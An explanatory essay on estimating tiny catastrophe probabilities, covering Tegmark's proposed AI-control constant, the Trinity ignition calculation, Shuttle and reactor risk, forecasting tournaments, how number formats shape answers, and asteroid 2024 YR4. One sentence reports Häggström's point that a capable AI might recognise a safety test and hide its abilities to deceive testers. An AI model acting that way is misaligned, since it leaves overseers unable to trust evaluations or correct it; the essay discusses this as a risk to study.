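He said his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This figure is conditional on somebody building such an AI. A person who accepted it but saw only a 10% chance of anyone building one would put the risk from it at 9%. The Guardian's report gives neither a time period nor the precautions the calculation assumes.

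Tegmark was more specific in September 2026, when he told CBS News that the probability of losing control "in the next few decades" was "way above 50%" if the world allowed "a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots". He gave no estimate for a race that governments restrained, but he presumably thinks the probability would be lower, since he campaigns for such restraint.

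Even a carefully calculated constant would need explaining, because in the paper it is the chance that one instance of supervision fails. The chance of keeping control shrinks each time people take the risk again. With a constant of 1% and 100 independent instances, the chance of keeping control throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The paper therefore says that researchers also need to know how often the risk arises. But Tegmark described the constant to The Guardian as "the probability that we will lose control", which sounds like the total risk across all instances.

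PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reported a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI "could pose" a threat to humanity. It is hard to know what the 90% means, because anything with any chance of happening could happen. The magazine also wrote that Compton had worked out the likelihood of a bomb "detonating in atmosphere", which was the purpose of the Trinity test. His calculation was about the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

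The paper also misstates Compton's own estimate. It gives the figure as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the one in Buck's article, and states that this estimate led him to support the test, even though it calls the story apocryphal. The Guardian's report on the paper gives one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. The sources therefore differ by a factor of 90 on the number that inspired the paper's proposal.

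### Measured and judged inputs

The main unknown in the ignition calculation was how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which Zucker and Reynolds eventually measured. After that, the main question left to judgement was whether the physicists had thought of every way the air might ignite.

Nobody has measured any of Carlsmith's six probabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure most of them before 2070. Pessimistic assumptions don't settle the question either. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller strengthened their conclusion by making pessimistic assumptions and still finding that a nuclear fire in the atmosphere would die out. Carlsmith's pessimistic values gave a risk of about 40%, and his optimistic ones still gave about 1%. Dividing the problem into steps does let a critic say which number is wrong and why, which nobody can do with a single estimate of 10%.

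The tournament measured opinions carefully, but its figures for extinction are still judgements. The follow-up came closest to the nuclear physicists' approach when its 22 participants looked for observations that would change people's minds. Measuring one cross section filled the largest gap in the argument about ignition, whereas one of the best observations the participants found in eight weeks would be expected to close about a twentieth of their disagreement about AI.

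Tegmark's proposal relies more on experiments, because researchers can test how well one existing AI system supervises another. They would then have to extrapolate the results to far more capable systems. The case for safety at Trinity also depended on long extrapolations, as Teller admitted, but it used well-tested laws about how nuclei repel each other and how hot matter radiates. There is no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

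Häggström adds that a sufficiently capable AI might recognize a safety test and hide what it can do, so a good result could mean either that the system is safe or that it has deceived its testers. Zucker and Reynolds did not face this problem in their work on nitrogen.

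## Checking small probabilities against a record

We may still be able to check an estimate against what happens even if nobody can measure its inputs. Weather forecasters compare their forecasts with the weather every day. Smaller probabilities take more cases to check, and engineers who gave very small probabilities of catastrophe for spacecraft and nuclear reactors waited decades for even a rough check.

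### What a clean record can show

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 10% chance each and another 100 events a 1% chance each. About 10 of the first hundred should happen. The count would rarely fall below 5 or rise above 16 by luck, so if 30 happen, the forecaster is clearly badly calibrated.

An equally large error is much harder to spot in the second hundred. If those events each have a 3% chance, three should happen on average instead of one, but there is still a one-in-five chance that at most one will. If none happens, the true probability could be 1%, 0.01% or zero.

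Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out what a record without any disasters supports. If each trial has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the upper bound, they look for the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Kent used the same number when he allowed for an average of three strangelets on the Moon. "95% confidence" here means that if the true probability were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

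To support an upper bound of three in a million, then, somebody would have to explode a million bombs without igniting the atmosphere, which would take about 2,700 years at one a day. The approximation doesn't work for a single trial, but by the exact formula, the outcome at Trinity excluded only a probability of ignition above 95%.

The 81 years since Trinity, treated as 81 trials, give an upper bound of nearly 4% a year on the risk that technology ends humanity. At that rate, humanity would have about a 2% chance of surviving another century. The bound assumes that the trials are alike and that a disaster would have left someone to record it, and neither assumption holds.

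### Why scores barely separate small forecasts

Forecasting tournaments grade people with scoring rules. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with the minus sign removed. A lower score is better under both rules.

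| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if the event happens | Logarithmic score if nothing happens | Logarithmic score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% for an event that does not happen get Brier scores that differ by only 0.0001. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts of superforecasters in tournaments scored 0.146 and those of ordinary forecasters 0.195, a gap hundreds of times larger. A tournament can therefore identify skilled forecasters without showing whether any of them can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% one.

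The logarithmic score penalizes a surprise more heavily. Compared with a forecaster who says 1%, one who says 0.01% gains about 0.01 on each question where the event doesn't happen and loses 4.6 when it does, which cancels the gains from about 460 uneventful questions. But this penalty applies only if an event happens, and if the true probability is 1% for each question, there is a 37% chance that 100 questions will pass without one. The forecaster who said 0.01% will then have the better score.

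### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

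The managers could have checked their estimate against the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might get the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk.

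NASA officials objected that the count came from unmanned rockets. Because the Shuttle carried people, they argued, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The first would be an estimate, and the second a statement of how much risk NASA would accept.

The Shuttle's record at that point was little evidence of whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate was right. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which by the rule of three supports an upper bound of about 1 in 8 on the probability of loss per flight. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record the managers could cite was almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under their own.

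By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. It had flown 135 flights, so the loss rate was about 1 in 68. If the risk per flight were 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would be 39%. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, that chance would be less than one in a million.

The comparison can also be made without Challenger. A critic could object that counting that loss is unfair, since people remember the managers' figure only because of it. One of the 110 flights after Challenger ended in disaster. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is about 1 in 900 at the managers' figure and 67% at the engineers' figure.

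The record therefore refutes 1 in 100,000 but can't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right. With only two losses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, and NASA changed the Shuttle's design during the program. The losses also had different causes, a failed joint in a solid rocket on Challenger and foam damage to Columbia's wing, so the record doesn't show that the engineers had foreseen what would go wrong. Feynman put the risk at around 1% and added that it was "difficult to be more accurate".

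### Core melts in nuclear reactors

In a *core melt*, a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, which can release large amounts of radioactivity. Early estimates of how often serious accidents might happen relied on opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 poll of experts, which the US Atomic Energy Commission used to put the risk of a particularly bad accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

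In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, began a three-year attempt to calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report. The study used *event trees*, which begin with a failure such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works or fails. For each system it used a *fault tree*, which traces a breakdown back to the parts or people that could cause it. With failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, the study could then estimate the probability of accidents that had never happened.

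The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for a melt somewhere among 100 reactors. American reactors of the relevant type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor per year. Because this bound is 300 times the study's figure, the record could not confirm an estimate that low, and the support for it had to come from the study's event trees and fault trees.

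The study's executive summary said that an accident killing 1,000 people or more at any of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteor killing that many in an American city. It acknowledged that there was "no way of proving" that the study had covered every important sequence of events, but said that a serious omission was unlikely.

#### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its September 1978 report, the group praised the method and called the study a substantial advance, but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had "greatly understated" their margins of error.

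One reason was *common-cause failure*, in which a single event disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a flood also knocks out both pumps 1 time in 1,000, both fail about 1 time in 900, eleven times as often. The group found that the study had been unable to quantify such failures properly.

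The commission accepted the criticism in a policy statement of 18 January 1979, which one of its lawyers, Stephen Lewis (1979), later sent to its licensing appeal board. The commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. On television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* said the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of "a 1975 report", which made the withdrawal sound broader than it was.

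Ten weeks after the policy statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a cooling malfunction, which operators made worse. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of the episode, *The Reactor Safety Study*, Thomas Wellock writes that WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk. A study can be right about how accidents happen even if it estimates their frequency poorly. Three Mile Island revived interest in the method.

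#### The record since then

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in power reactors by the end of 2011, at Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Reactors worldwide had run for 14,766 reactor-years, so the rate was about one melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number of melts by then was 0.7, and the chance of four or more was about 1 in 140.

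The observed rate depends a good deal on what people count. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, but Rose and Sweeting treated them as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three. They also left out military and experimental reactors. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* has a longer list that includes experimental reactors, and the book chapter *General Conclusions* counts even more. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body, counts only three "significant accidents" in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

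| Count | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | Over 20,000 | At most 1 in 6,700 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | About 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

All four rates are higher than 1 in 20,000, but WASH-1400 studied American water-cooled reactors, and most of these accidents happened elsewhere. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* notes that people often respond to a nuclear accident abroad with "we don't build our reactors that way". That can be an excuse, but it is true of Chernobyl, a Soviet design that WASH-1400 never examined.

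American power reactors had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%, so the American record doesn't refute the study. The record doesn't confirm the study either, because one melt is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 147,000 per reactor-year. WASH-1400 gave its accident probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five. If that margin applies to core melts, the upper end of the study's range is 1 in 4,000, close to the worldwide rate, although the Lewis group thought such margins were too narrow.

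These comparisons test the study's estimate of how often cores melt. They provide little evidence about the number of deaths, which the executive summary had emphasized, and they don't measure today's risk. Visualizing Energy points out that most of the events on its longer list happened in the industry's early years, and that designers, operators and regulators have learned from them.

The worldwide record is therefore evidence that WASH-1400's figure was several times too low for reactors in general. NASA's managers were wrong about the Shuttle by a factor of more than 1,000, and they had no derivation for a critic to correct.

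### How accurate are forecasters?

Forecasters have a much longer record than reactors, but mainly on questions where neither answer would be very surprising. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the first 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, the most striking result was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

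About one in 43 of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration. But there were three other surprises, on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
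| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four results are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have been wrong about all four. It would therefore be fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

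An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that from 2021 to 2023 he compared forecasts of AI test scores with the actual scores, some of which fell in "the far right tail" of the forecasts. Superforecasters hired through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. The crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. AI researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not.

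Forecasters also sometimes expect too much change. In the Institute's tournament, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

#### Accuracy and views on extinction

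The experts came closer on AI and had also given a higher probability of extinction from AI, but the Institute's data don't support putting more trust in their higher figure. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the more accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100.

This was a weak test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers only questions resolved by mid-2025, and many of them had nothing to do with AI. The participants were also about equally accurate, which makes it hard to tell whether the better forecasters had different views. The result gives no reason to prefer the high figures or the low ones.

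Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The Institute explains that the rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. Applied to human extinction, the same rule would have been right for as long as there have been people, and it would stay right until extinction happened.

More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their logarithmic scores will be 4.6 and 2.4, and if he doesn't, they will be 0.01 and 0.09. Most forecasts of extinction by 2030 were so low that their scores will hardly differ if humanity survives until then.

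#### Why the skill may not carry over

Someone whose forecasts for the next year are badly calibrated deserves less trust when forecasting the next century. But good short-term calibration doesn't show that a person can estimate the probability of extinction.

Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, and no one gets that feedback about extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on tournament questions, many of them about geopolitics and economics. Tournament organizers choose questions with clear answers and short deadlines, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* notes that such questions lack the messiness of real situations.

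Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust from there. That works when the future resembles the past, but people who fear advanced AI argue that it won't. Long experience of a stable world could make forecasters too confident if those people are right, though it protects forecasters from a persuasive story if they are wrong. Forecasters' record on short-term questions doesn't show who is right.

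### Partial checks

There are too few core melts for good statistics, but there are many lesser accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) used a list of 99 nuclear events that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a *power law*, in which the share of events costing at least *S* falls in proportion to 1/*S*^0.7. Events costing at least ten times as much were therefore about five times rarer, and about 1 in 126 events costing over $1 million should cost over $1 billion. The curves that engineers had calculated with methods like Rasmussen's fell much faster, and underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar accidents by a factor of about 100.

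After Chernobyl, the rate of such events fell by roughly 70%, but the proportion that became very costly did not change noticeably. A drop in small accidents therefore does not by itself show that large ones have fallen by even more. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) also used past accidents to estimate that, with 388 reactors, there is a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

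This kind of extrapolation assumes that large accidents come from the same process as small ones. In reactors they often do, as one safety barrier fails after another. An AI catastrophe might not be a larger version of any accident so far, so an estimate of its probability based on a count of minor AI incidents could be too high or too low.

**Warning signs.** Feynman argued that if the risk of losing a Shuttle was not tiny, flights would show trouble before one was lost. Several flights before Challenger did show trouble, when hot gas eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the solid rockets. As an illustration, if 5 of 24 flights had a near miss and 1 near miss in 10 ends in disaster, the risk per flight is about 2%. The 1 in 10 is a guess, but it would have to be about 1 in 20,000 to bring the risk down to the managers' figure.

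NASA officials had instead treated the erosion as reassuring. It was only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in an experiment, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". In engineering, a bridge with a safety factor of three could carry three times its expected load without damage. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so they had no safety factor. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

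People can also redefine a warning sign so that it no longer counts as one. Inspectors found cracks in the turbine blades of the Shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA began to count only completely broken blades, and by that definition no engine had failed. It is safer to write down what would count as a warning before anyone sees the results, as the sceptics and worriers did when they looked for cruxes about AI.

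**Coherence across questions.** Forecasts can contradict each other even when each is possible on its own. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year and at less than 5% over the next century has made a mistake, because 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century. So has a forecaster who gives a higher probability to extinction by AI than to extinction from any cause. These checks can expose careless numbers, but they can't show which of several coherent forecasts is most accurate. The tournament's experts and superforecasters could each have been coherent and still have disagreed about AI as much as they did.

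Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The highest estimate is at least 1,000 times the lowest, so some of them had to be badly wrong. Comparing them could have shown this before the Shuttle's first flight.

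Agreement between estimators is less informative when they share data or methods, but a second team can still find mistakes. Feynman thought the Shuttle's flight software had the best safety checks of the systems he examined. After the programmers had tested their own work, a separate group tested it again as a suspicious customer would. Any error found at that stage counted as very serious, and the group traced how it had arisen. They had found only about six such errors, and NASA learned from each without losing a Shuttle.

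## How the form of a number changes what people answer and hear

The format in which people are asked to give a forecast can change their answers by far more than experts disagree with one another. It also affects how readers understand the published number.

### Two per cent or one in thirty million

During its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute discovered how much the format of a number matters. It also surveyed 912 members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute. When they were asked for percentages, their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and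 experts think about existential risks* that he at first wondered whether his team had learned anything by asking the experts.

In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities. The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

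| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The examples gave people no new information about AI, war or disease. For comparison, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was only about eight times the superforecasters'.

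The Institute had changed both the answer format and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, though both probably matter. In three experiments on unlikely hazards, psychologists asked some people for "1 in x" and others for "x in 100,000". The format strongly affected the size of the estimates, even when people could see comparison risks. Karger's team then tested the examples by removing the least likely ones from the list. Several people gave the lowest probability still listed. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

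The tiny answers are not necessarily right. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament almost agreed on the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, which they put at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Past data helped most with that question. The public's answer of 1 in 15 million covered all causes, including natural ones, yet it is 600 times smaller, so the two figures can't both be right.

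The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, so the ratio hardly changed. The respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but not of how large any of the dangers is. This is a reason to ask people how many times more likely one event is than another, and then work out the probabilities from an event whose probability is known. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes earlier work in which this *ratio method* had an advantage over asking directly. To use the method for extinction, researchers would still need one trustworthy figure to start from.

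### What an answer of 1% or 5% can mean

Someone who thinks extinction by AI is possible but extremely unlikely may naturally answer 1% on a percentage scale, because people rarely use decimals in everyday estimates. Karger recounts that Lina Khan was asked for her estimate on a *New York Times* podcast when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. By his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist, and then answered about 15%.

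Errors near the bottom of the scale also tend to be upward, because people can overestimate a tiny probability by a lot but can't answer less than zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an *end-of-scale effect*. If 100 people all believe a risk is 0.1%, but ten of them carelessly write 10%, the mean rises to about 1.1%, and careless answers that are too low can't offset the increase. The median stays at 0.1%, which is one advantage of reporting medians. But the median doesn't help if most people make the same mistake, as they may have done in the Institute's survey.

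So when people with no practice at small probabilities answer 1% or 5%, we learn little more than that they don't rule the event out. An online survey of 395 Americans also found a median of 5% for human extinction within 100 years, but both surveys could share the same bias, so their agreement doesn't make 5% more credible.

AI Impacts' median of 5% came from researchers, who may be less affected than the public. Many experts have thought about the question before anyone asks them, and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. But when Karger gave his interview, the Institute had not repeated the experiment with either group. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would matter, because dividing 5% by 600 instead of 600,000 gives about 1 in 12,000. Answers of 20% or 50% are harder to explain this way, since few people who meant "one in a million" would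 write 50%.

### Practising on risks with known answers

Researchers can test which formats work best by asking about rare events whose rates are known. Karger tried this with his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asking how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is around 1 in 50,000.

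In this case, an example made the answer larger and more accurate. One person's guess proves little, but it shows that comparisons don't always lower estimates. They seem most useful when people can reason about which of two events is more common. It is much harder to judge whether AI is more likely to end humanity than a newborn is to become president.

The Institute has begun a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on which methods produce the most accurate forecasts of unlikely events. Karger said that some methods had done better than others in answers from the first few hundred people, but that this difference might not last. He suggested working up to questions about extinction in stages, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill someone in 50 years' time. Past records still help with that question, although technology could change the answer.

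Specialists can struggle with answer formats too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes doctors who had to estimate thousands of probabilities for cancer of the oesophagus. A line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1 gave them too little guidance. The researchers then asked them to imagine 100 patients with certain characteristics, but the disease was so rare in the Netherlands that the doctors found this nearly impossible. Comparing the event with a lottery took too long. The researchers eventually designed their own method, writing out each question in ordinary words and marking the line with both numbers and verbal labels. The doctors could then give many probabilities quickly. This doesn't show that the same scale would work for tiny risks of catastrophe, so a survey about them should probably use at least two formats and report how far the answers differ.

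### "1 in X" in print

Readers can also misunderstand small probabilities because of how writers express them. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give an American's yearly risk of death as 1 in 3.5 million from terrorism, 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. In this form, the smallest risk has the largest number. The same risks are about 29, 13 and 11 deaths a year per 100 million people, which are much easier to compare.

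Experiments support using a fixed denominator. In *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks* (1999), Grimes and Snively asked women which of two risks was greater. Nearly three-quarters answered correctly when the risks were given as 2.6 and 8.9 in 1,000, but only a little over half did when the same risks were given as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112.

The "1 in X" form can also make a risk feel larger. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a chance such as 1 in 200 to be greater than the same chance written as 5 in 1,000. Perhaps the "1" makes them think of a particular person. In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) found that the effect was real but smaller than the first studies suggested.

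The medical experiments gave people a number and asked how large it felt, whereas the Institute's survey asked people to supply the number themselves. Their results seem to conflict, since "1 in X" went with far lower answers in the survey, but they measure different things. A format that produces low answers won't necessarily make a published risk sound low.

A percentage also has a fixed denominator, 100, and works well down to about 1%. Below that, it needs decimals, which readers easily misread. Three in a million is 0.0003%, and dropping a zero after the decimal point makes it ten times larger.

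### Words such as "very unlikely"

Words avoid false precision, but people disagree about what the words mean. In 1961, before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, US military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *Value of Precision* that Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable, while the officer who had written it expected people to read it as "not too good".

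The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, tries to prevent such confusion by defining its terms. "Unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 33%, "very unlikely" 0 to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probability sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. They read "very unlikely" as more probable than the panel intended and "very likely" as less probable, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought their answers closer to the intended meaning, and Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same in 24 countries in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*.

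Even readers who know the definitions would learn little from these terms about small risks of catastrophe. Each of the three terms sets only an upper bound, so the true probability could be zero. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers 1 in 200, three in a million and Bethe's "simply impossible", so a risk could become thousands of times larger and still have the same label.

*Value of Precision* (2017) used a large forecasting tournament on world politics to show that explicit probabilities were also more informative in ordinary forecasting than the vaguer terms analysts usually prefer. The advantage did not depend on very high or low estimates, or on short time horizons. But like other tournament results, the result doesn't show that forecasters can tell one tiny probability from another.

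### Does giving a range cost trust?

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people lose trust, as officials sometimes fear. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* reports their five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Some people read a single figure, such as one for unemployment, and others read the figure with a range. The range reduced trust in the number only slightly and had little effect on trust in the source. A vague remark that the true value might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

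These experiments used measurable facts with fairly narrow ranges. The range for a risk of catastrophe can be very wide, and readers might react differently to "between 0.1% and 20%". A writer should still give that range if it reflects what is known, because a single figure would hide the disagreement.

A range also doesn't explain where a number came from. Karger described research on why US intelligence agencies made little use of forecasts from their own prediction experiments, although the forecasts were accurate. Some of the obstacles were bureaucratic, but decision-makers also wanted to know the reasoning behind the forecasts and were not ready "to just take a number and run". He thought this might be a good thing.

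### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. In early 2025, astronomers' published estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 changed almost daily. According to Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032*, the estimate started at a little over 1%, had risen to 3.1% by February, and was close to zero by the end of that month.

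The asteroid's path had not changed. Astronomers had only a few weeks of observations, so they could not say exactly where it would be almost eight years later. Its possible positions formed a long, thin region in space, which can be treated as a line. If the Earth lies on the line and every position is equally likely, then

chance of impact ≈ width of the Earth ÷ length of the line

The Earth is about 12,700 km wide. The lengths below are worked backwards from the published percentages to illustrate the reasoning. They are not the astronomers' own figures.

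| Stage | Length of the line | Is the target on it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, late January 2025 | 1,200,000 km | Yes | 1.1% |
| Earth, mid-February 2025 | 410,000 km | Yes | 3.1% |
| Earth, end of February 2025 | Shorter still | No | Almost zero |
| Moon, June 2025 | 81,000 km | Yes | 4.3% |

Each new observation shortened the line, so the Earth took up a larger share of it while the line still crossed the Earth. Once the line no longer reached the Earth, the chance fell sharply.

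Discover quotes Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, as saying that commonly "the odds of impact go up before they drop to zero". But astronomers could not have known that this particular estimate would rise, so they had no reason to announce 3% from the start. When the line of an asteroid's possible positions shrinks to about a third of its length, the Earth has only about a one-in-three chance of still being on it. Of 100 asteroids at the 1.1% stage, about 66 would drop to zero at the next step and 34 would rise to 3.1%. One of those 34 would hit. The average over all 100 is still 1.1%, so the first estimate was right given what the astronomers knew.

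#### How agencies and newspapers presented it

The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations' space office. The 1% threshold for telling people about a risk had been agreed years earlier, so nobody had to decide under pressure whether this asteroid deserved a warning.

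Astronomers also rated the asteroid on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which is for objects with at least a 1% chance of causing local destruction. The official description of that level adds that new observations will most likely return the object to 0. The asteroid stayed at level 3 while its estimated chance of impact nearly tripled, so people who followed only the rating, and not the percentage, would not have seen the increase.

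Strickland (2026), in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*, writes that scientists once considered 2024 YR4 the riskiest asteroid ever observed. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* calls it the most dangerous discovered in the last 20 years. The difference is probably due to Apophis, an asteroid found in 2004. Apophis's chance of impact peaked slightly lower than 2024 YR4's, at 2.7%, but it is several times wider and reached level 4 on the Torino scale. Whether 2024 YR4 was the riskiest therefore depends on whether risk means only the probability of an impact or also includes the damage it would do.

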